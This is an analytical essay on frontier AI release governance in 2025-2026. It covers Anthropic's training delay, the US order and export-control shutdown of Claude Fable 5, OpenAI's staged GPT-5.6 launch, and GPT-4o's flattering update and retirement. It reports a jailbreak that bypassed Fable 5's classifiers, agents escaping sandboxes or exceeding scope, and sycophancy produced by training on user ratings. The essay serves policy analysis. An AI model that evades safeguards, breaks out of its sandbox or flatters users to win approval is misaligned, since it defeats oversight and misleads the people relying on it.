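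Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of Amodei's essay. Investors had been able to read about the pretraining delay for five weeks, and MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global ones at that day's close. Funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay. The rise therefore doesn't establish that investors like caution, but it counts against the idea that any delay immediately lowers a company's share price. However, a six-week delay in training a future model threatens much less revenue than withholding one that customers are waiting for.

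### Delaying while rivals continue

Amodei hopes that other developers will follow. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful practices attract staff and customers, so competitors adopt them. There is some evidence for this. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, after Amodei promised in his September essay to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal. But a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by postponing a model, and it gives up nothing by expressing support.

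Postponement is harder to sustain. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the month Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, Anthropic could repeat such a delay only two or three times before losing a typical lead. In his September essay, Amodei wrote of gaining an extra year or two for alignment research, which is more time than any single company could secure through such delays.

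In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI claims that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and says that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It proposes common capability thresholds that no developer may pass without showing adequate safeguards, and favours basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt it competitively cannot be verified from the statement alone, and it helps the company's case for rules that would also bind its competitors. The pause lasted 11 days, which suggests that OpenAI was unwilling to stop for long or did not need to.

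How much a rival can undo the benefits of a company's delay depends on the delay's purpose. OpenAI's sandbox repairs made its own agents less likely to escape, regardless of what Google or Anthropic did. The software fixes from Project Glasswing also remain useful after another company builds a similar model, but defenders lose their head start in finding more flaws to fix once attackers can use that model. A delay meant to give society more time before AI reaches some dangerous level achieves the least, because AI will reach that level as soon as any capable developer chooses to build it.

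RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, thinks Anthropic's refusal to stop alone is rational. If development has about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only 60% when someone else does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by leaving the race. The conclusion follows from those numbers, which are only his illustration. But any developer that trusts itself more than its rivals can make the same calculation, and if all of them do, none will stop.

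## The US government and model releases in 2026

A government can break this deadlock by making every developer wait. In June 2026 the US government took three more limited steps: it invited developers to show it their strongest models before release, ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, and asked OpenAI to limit a launch at first to a short list of customers. Congress had not passed a law for any of these steps.

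### The order of 2 June

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal departments 60 days to design a framework for releasing "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its cyber capabilities pass a threshold, which the departments set through a classified benchmarking process. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The definition leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, so a model could be dangerous in those ways without being covered.

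Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before a first, limited release to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials. The order doesn't set how long the partners should have the model before general release.

The order also gives the testers no power to act on a bad result. Under Section 3, nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If testers discovered on day 20 that a model could break into power stations, they could warn the developer, but the order wouldn't let them stop the release. However, Section 5 leaves the government's other legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

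An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in late May, but Trump cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, lobbied against the draft overnight. Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" getting in the way of the US lead over China. The order he signed in June was nearly identical except for the shorter window. A month is probably enough to run benchmarks and look for jailbreaks, but it is short for repairing the flaws such a model finds in other people's software.

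Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the order was voluntary in name only and that such open-ended orders give officials more ways to control AI, including its content. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden found no penalties for not taking part, but warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

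### Claude Fable 5, from release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order, when the departments still had more than seven weeks to design the framework.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models without a licence, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
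| 26 June | The department lets certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the restrictions on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide |

The order of 12 June was a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and working for Anthropic. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off the affected models for everyone worldwide, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

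A shutdown within hours was possible only because Anthropic hosted the models itself and hadn't published their weights.

### Two accounts of one jailbreak

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic and the government roughly agree on these facts but disagree about how dangerous this was.

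Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this a "safety margin". It says the Amazon researchers bypassed the block on requests within this margin but did not gain access to the dangerous capabilities that the margin protects.

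Officials gave the press a harsher account. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, they said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. They also complained that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying that officials gave no details in the first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

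The government's account on the record is shorter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers rated the safeguards more highly than the officials who spoke to FOX Business did, but Anthropic is the only public source for CAISI's view.

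Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its claim is easier to check because the company named the models that matched Fable 5, and anyone with the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. The officials who made the claim about full cyber abilities spoke anonymously and gave no evidence. The lifting of the order doesn't show who was right, since officials could have lifted it because Anthropic had fixed a serious fault or because they had come to see the fault as minor.

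The fix was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker who can keep trying could still get through. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give about a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for repeated misuse.

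The new classifier stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Fable 5's users then get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. If the classifier wrongly stopped one extra request in 1,000 and users sent 20 million harmless programming requests a day, 20,000 of them would go to the weaker model. These extra stops continue long after the shutdown has ended. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things anyway, users are getting worse answers in exchange for very little protection.

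More testing before release might not have prevented the episode. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The Amazon report still reached the government within three days of release. The earlier testers had either missed this technique or not thought it important. A 30-day window would help in the first case only if testers tried the right techniques, and in the second only if everyone had agreed beforehand what counts as a serious jailbreak.

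Anthropic has since begun drafting such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four measures: how much more it lets the user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first. A government might reasonably add a fifth measure, the likelihood of a larger breach given a small one.

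### Export law as a way to stop a model

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence, in what companies call an "is-informed" letter. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China.

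To apply these rules to Fable 5, the department had to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item, whereas earlier rules had covered weights or source code. It also had to treat use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software isn't one. Members of Congress had introduced a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department the power to control such access. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the finding of risk had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

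An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggested way round the difficulty. A model's individual answers might count as technology if they contained information necessary to make another controlled item. But Lutnick's letter named the models, not particular answers, and didn't say which controlled items they would help anyone make.

The procedure also had few checks. Kessler said that an is-informed letter doesn't need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the statute's consultation and public notice requirements, whether other models had the same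 capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who could decide to restore access.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for an order that lasts 18 days, because the government can withdraw the order before a judge rules and could then use the same legal theory for the next model.

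### GPT-5.6 and release by request

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the US government asked it to restrict early access to the model. On 24 June Sam Altman told staff that the government wanted the model to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and that officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traces the request to conversations with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and describes it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

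Mayer Brown quotes a launch announcement of 26 June without naming the developer, but the details match OpenAI's announcement. The developer said it had previewed the models' capabilities to the government and given it the list of partners. It called the limited release a "short-term step" while it worked with officials on a "repeatable process for future model releases". OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began.

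This was a staged release in which government officials helped choose the first group. It resembled the framework in the June order, which didn't exist yet. Participation was formally voluntary, but OpenAI's managers had seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's model less than two weeks before Altman spoke to staff.

| | Order on Fable 5 | Request on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export control law, applied in a new way | None needed, because OpenAI agreed |
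| Stated standard | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence, with no technical threshold | Concern about cybersecurity, with no reported threshold |
| Appeal | A licence application, a lawsuit or negotiation | OpenAI could refuse, but a customer left off the list had no formal decision to contest |
| Cost to users | Everyone lost a working model for about 19 days | Most people waited 13 days for a model they had never used |
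| What the delay bought | A review of the jailbreak and a new classifier | Use by selected partners, and work on a release process |

The request disrupted users much less. Nobody had built software on GPT-5.6 when the limits began, whereas Fable 5's customers lost a model they had started to use, without notice. A developer can also plan around a request made before launch. A government that wants more time should therefore ask for it before general release, and keep recalls for dangers that appear only afterwards.

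It is less clear whether the request made anyone safer. The Fable 5 order at least led to a specific change that outsiders can evaluate. For GPT-5.6, the announcement that Mayer Brown quotes describes developing a process but no particular test that the model had to pass. The partners may have found and fixed important flaws during those 13 days, but nobody can count that as a benefit of waiting unless officials publish what changed.

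The two methods also depend on each other. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward if the framework was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the June order's pathway. Sources told FOX Business that officials had already described Fable 5 to Anthropic as the first test case for the order. A developer that refuses a voluntary review therefore risks a licence requirement, even though the order itself disclaims licensing. This makes Thierer's complaint about voluntarism look stronger than when he made it.

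### Proposals for a legal power to block releases

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the government should have the power to block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). When the government did reverse a release, Anthropic complied but objected that such decisions should follow a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It added that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model, since testers can find narrow jailbreaks in all of them. That would follow if the government had adopted such a standard, but it didn't state its standard in the letter.

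Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out the June proposal. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations by developers that earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research. Developers would have to test for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and for the automation of AI research. They would have to hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review. The government could block or deter a dangerous deployment, with fines that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and repeated violations.

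In November Amodei extended this to five principles for legislation:

- Developers would assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test each frontier model.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- The 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones would become compulsory, and a regulator could extend it.
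- The law would limit the pace of development across the industry.

The main change since June is that the proposed power to block would also cover training and internal use. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that regulators could stop any of these activities if they judged the risk unacceptable. This could include tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the two proposals. It would also address the objection in *Beware delaying public deployment* to rules that apply only at public release.

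ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) describes two methods Amodei considers for the fifth principle. One is to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. The other is to prohibit models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second because it rewards developers for making their models safer, while a cap slows careful and careless developers alike. However, a cap is simpler to enforce because an inspector can count chips and hours, while the second method requires someone to judge whether safeguards have improved enough.

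### Discretion, competition and capture

That judgement worries many opponents. After the Fable 5 order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government had shown it could stop a frontier model, but had not shown who should decide, what evidence should trigger the decision, or how the public would know it was justified. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A statute could reduce this problem by requiring officials to publish a standard and their reasons, give the developer a chance to fix the fault, and decide by a set date. Its drafters could use the twelve questions to Lutnick as a checklist.

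Legislators can't remove all discretion without creating gaps. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to stay within scope, and a law that listed only cyber capabilities might have given regulators no ground to act on that failure.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, doubts that release is the right moment for government review. She told Axios that people could misuse unreleased models inside a company or leak them to adversaries, and suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Reviews would then depend less on launch dates, so testers would face less pressure to finish before an announced release, and developers couldn't avoid review by not releasing a model.

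InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Trump's main argument against strict rules is that China might catch up. Amodei puts the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months, and would protect it by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off China's remote access to data centres. How much a rule reduces that lead depends on what it delays. A 30-day review before release shortens the lead by about a month, and only once, because the developer can build the next model in the meantime. A wait before using each model in research can slow every later model too, so the delays accumulate. Amodei's fourth principle, which is meant to slow that research, therefore puts much more of the lead at risk than the June order does.

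Anthropic claims that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. If so, shutting down Fable 5 did not keep those capabilities from anyone willing to use a Chinese model. Regulators considering a block on an American model would therefore have to test rival models as well.

Large developers may also shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic has promised to send staff to work beside the government's testers, provide computing power for their research, and supply evaluations that the government can apply to the whole industry. The government probably needs this help, but a company that supplies the tests gains influence over what its competitors must pass. Under the June proposal, developers would also choose their own evaluators, who would have a reason to please their clients. Amodei later called for tests by agencies or licensed organisations, which would reduce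 this second risk if the agency, not the developer, assigned the tester.

The size limits help address a different complaint, that regulation entrenches large companies by burdening small ones. Anthropic's proposal would place most of the burden on Anthropic and its biggest rivals, but it would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply.

### The September accord and the law in December

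On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to have both an internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the controls work. An independent committee of each company's board would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

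Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. The companies will meet to develop standards themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord focuses more than the June order did on what happens inside a company before release, including whether models break into systems they weren't meant to touch. But if an auditor finds that the controls have failed, the company still decides whether to delay the model. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that voluntary commitments aren't enough, because one company that breaks them can endanger the public.

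At the start of December 2026, US developers could still release a frontier model without the federal government's permission. The June order and the September accord are voluntary. California's and New York's laws require developers to disclose their safety practices but not to obtain a permit. On 30 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Fable or Mythos, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Kessler's testimony two weeks later shows that the department still claimed the power to require one.

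Amodei wants Congress to set minimum federal rules, let states adopt stricter ones, and keep companies liable for the harm they cause even when they comply. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), his timing reflects the November elections, after which Democrats will take over Congress in January. A bill would still need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

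## GPT-4o: hurried tests, a withdrawn update and a retirement

OpenAI alone decided when to launch, update, remove, bring back and finally retire GPT-4o, which it released on 13 May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for almost 15 months. No government set any of these dates. Some staff complained that they had too little time to test the model before launch, and some users later complained that its removal left them no time to adjust.

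### A launch date set before the tests

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported (in an article republished by the Sun Journal) that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date for GPT-4o and that the safety team had to finish its tests before then. The model was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which then dealt with catastrophes such as biological attacks. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Three people who spoke anonymously said that members of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

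OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, confirmed that the tests took one week. He called the timing "squeezed" but said it was enough.

The critics and the company therefore agree that the tests took a week and that the schedule was tight, but they disagree about whether this made the tests worse. The critics' objection to the procedure is well supported, because the team member said it was not the best way to work. Their case about the result is weaker, since even the employees who disliked the hurry expected GPT-4o to pass.

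Two former employees made broader complaints. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described rushed safety work "in service of meeting the shipping date". But Saunders had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so he was describing an earlier pattern.

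The preparedness team had expected the problem, and in April it agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A fallback version is a sensible way to protect testing from a deadline, because testers can report a bad result without delaying or cancelling the launch. It doesn't protect against a fault that both versions share, or one that nobody tests for.

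GPT-4o's best-known faults turned out to be its flattery and its effect on people who relied on it emotionally. A second week of tests for catastrophic misuse would almost certainly not have revealed either.

### Rivals and shorter tests

A launch date chosen by management forces a schedule on the testers. The Post didn't report why OpenAI's leaders chose May. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported similar haste with a later OpenAI model, o3. According to The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had only days for o3, whereas GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

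The number of days is a crude measure of how thorough testing was. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to automated tests that saved time. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but other tests are harder to speed up. To learn what a determined attacker could do, testers may train a model further on specialised material, which requires custom data and outside experts. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

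Some testers also evaluated checkpoints, versions of a model still in development. A former employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

An omitted test is better evidence of harmful haste than a short timetable, because it shows something the developer didn't find out. But it doesn't establish that competition was the cause. A company might skip an expensive test even without rivals, and the sources were describing their managers' motives. Internal records of when and why OpenAI moved a launch date would be better evidence of the cause than the sources' accounts or Heidecke's assurance.

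### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, a behaviour AI researchers call sycophancy. According to VentureBeat (2025), it praised virtually any idea, and users reported that it even supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), which was longer, disclosed that some of OpenAI's own testers had had doubts before the launch.

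The fault came from training. OpenAI has a model write several responses, scores them with a set of "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

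The new version then went through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Conversations with expert staff | How the model behaved in use | Some concern about tone and style, and a feeling that something was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus high-stakes answers, such as those about suicide | No test for flattery |
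| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted.

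### Why the small trial looked good

The trial was a form of staged release, and it failed to catch the model's flattery because flattery improved the scores. People often like hearing that their ideas are good, so a flattering version can get more thumbs up and win more side-by-side comparisons.

OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the model, so the trial partly measured whether training had raised those ratings and was not a fully independent test of the model.

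More users wouldn't have solved this. Suppose users rate 10,000 responses from each version, and approve of 60% from the old one and 63% from the new one. The gain is 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. With a million ratings for each version, the margin shrinks to about 0.13 points. OpenAI would then be much surer that users preferred the new version, but it still wouldn't know whether the new version's praise had led anyone to give up a job or stop taking medicine.

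In Gans's model of learning from use, wider use makes people more likely to discover a harm. This assumption holds only if they measure something that gets worse when the harm occurs. In the earlier worked example, a pilot that cannot reveal the harm is worth less than never using the system.

Yet full release exposed the fault within three days. The larger number of users probably helped, but so did the way they described the flattery in their own words and shared examples in public, which is far more informative than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. OpenAI could have collected some of this evidence from a small trial by asking participants what had changed. It could also have found the flattery without any users, by giving both versions a few hundred bad plans and counting how many each one approved.

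The expert testers had come closest to noticing the problem. But their doubts were vague and the numbers looked good, so OpenAI went ahead with the launch, which it later called "the wrong call". The previous version of GPT-4o was working, and waiting a week would only have delayed a modest improvement. In that position it is usually worth finding out what the testers have noticed, even though a developer that stops for every complaint about tone will release very little.

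### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI could reverse the update because it ran the model on its own servers. After two days of monitoring, it decided on Sunday 27 April that the model was behaving unacceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

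OpenAI then changed its rules for releasing updates:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the checks before release.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

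The rule on blocking addresses the mistake most directly, but it has no threshold, and OpenAI's managers still decide how much a tester's unease should count. Volunteer testers may not help much with flattery, because they can enjoy it as much as anyone else. Announcements should be more useful. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, so users had to work out for themselves that their chatbot had changed.

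### Signs that a short trial would miss

Emotional reliance develops over months, so even a well-designed trial of a few days could miss it. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 137,154 posts from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum by topic, then tracked how common each topic was from day to day. Posts about using ChatGPT for mental health support, and about emotional attachment to it, began to rise soon after GPT-4o's launch. A monitoring method they designed could have detected the rise by October 2024, six months before the flattering update.

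The evidence that GPT-4o caused the rise is only suggestive. The main analysis allowed trends to change direction only at the dates of 12 major OpenAI releases, so a change with some other cause in spring 2024 could have appeared to start with GPT-4o. Reddit's users are also younger and more often male than the public, and what people choose to post about may not match what they do. An increase in posts about emotional support isn't in itself evidence of harm. But the method would have given OpenAI a reason to investigate, using public data that wasn't part of its own trial.

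### Removal, return and retirement

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

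Those subscribers didn't always get the model they chose. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model during a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It said it had since given newer models more personality and more tone settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Business and education customers could keep using it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else.

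The 0.1% figure makes the remaining demand look smaller than it may have been. It amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. If the total included people on free accounts, who couldn't choose GPT-4o, the share among those who could was higher. The option was also easy to miss. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit user who found the older models "buried in settings". Still, most subscribers had evidently moved on, and keeping an old model in service takes staff and computing power away from the models most people use.

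### Who wanted the model back

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines the protest of August 2025. Two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts made on X by 381 accounts over nine days. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks. One person described losing a "partner" in a creative business. Others mourned a friend, and some credited the model with helping them through depression.

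Lai also found that users who felt coerced were more likely to demand rights. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 (52%) used the language of rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of posts with milder complaints or none. The sample is small, and people who write about being forced may be more inclined to write about rights too. The finding fits the history, since OpenAI restored a choice of models in August.

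Wu covered a longer period, collecting 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Users cited trust or an emotional bond in 37% of the posts that included a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and the lack of an equivalent replacement in 28%. They called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46% of the posts that included a demand, for continued access in 42%, and for compensation or a similar remedy in only about 1%.

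Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts into categories. Wu has published reliability checks only for the reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder, so the percentages for demands are less certain. Both studies also examined people who had joined a protest, and the average account in Wu's collection had posted about ten times. The studies can therefore show what committed users wanted, but not how common such attachment was among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who had "cried all morning", but its comments are a selection too.

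### Had newer models lost their empathy?

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, the smaller reasoning model o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A language model scored each of the 2,100 responses from 1 to 10.

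| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The most serious failure came in a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-4o was better at avoiding unsafe advice. In a conversation about panic attacks, it scored 9.68 on this measure, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

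These results are weak evidence that users imagined the loss of warmth. All the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, which left little room to show a difference that a regular user might feel. The scripted users couldn't react to what the model wrote, and GPT-5-mini is not the full GPT-5. Keeman's company makes the scoring software, and nobody had yet compared its scores with those of human experts. The findings about crises are more useful, because they point to a specific fault that other researchers can test for. They also suggest that replacing GPT-4o fixed one fault and made another worse.

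### Retiring a model with known faults

The best argument for retiring GPT-4o is that it may have served its most attached users worst. Someone who relies on a chatbot during a crisis needs it to recognize the crisis, and may be unable to judge whether it has. OpenAI had learned in April 2025 that users' approval is a poor measure of whether a model is good for them, and the thousands of posts praising GPT-4o should be read with the same caution.

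But those posts are good evidence on whether abrupt removal would hurt people. The sudden end of even an unhealthy bond can cause distress. Other users relied on the model for ordinary work, and for them its removal was a practical loss. OpenAI could have avoided some of the harm to both groups by warning them first.

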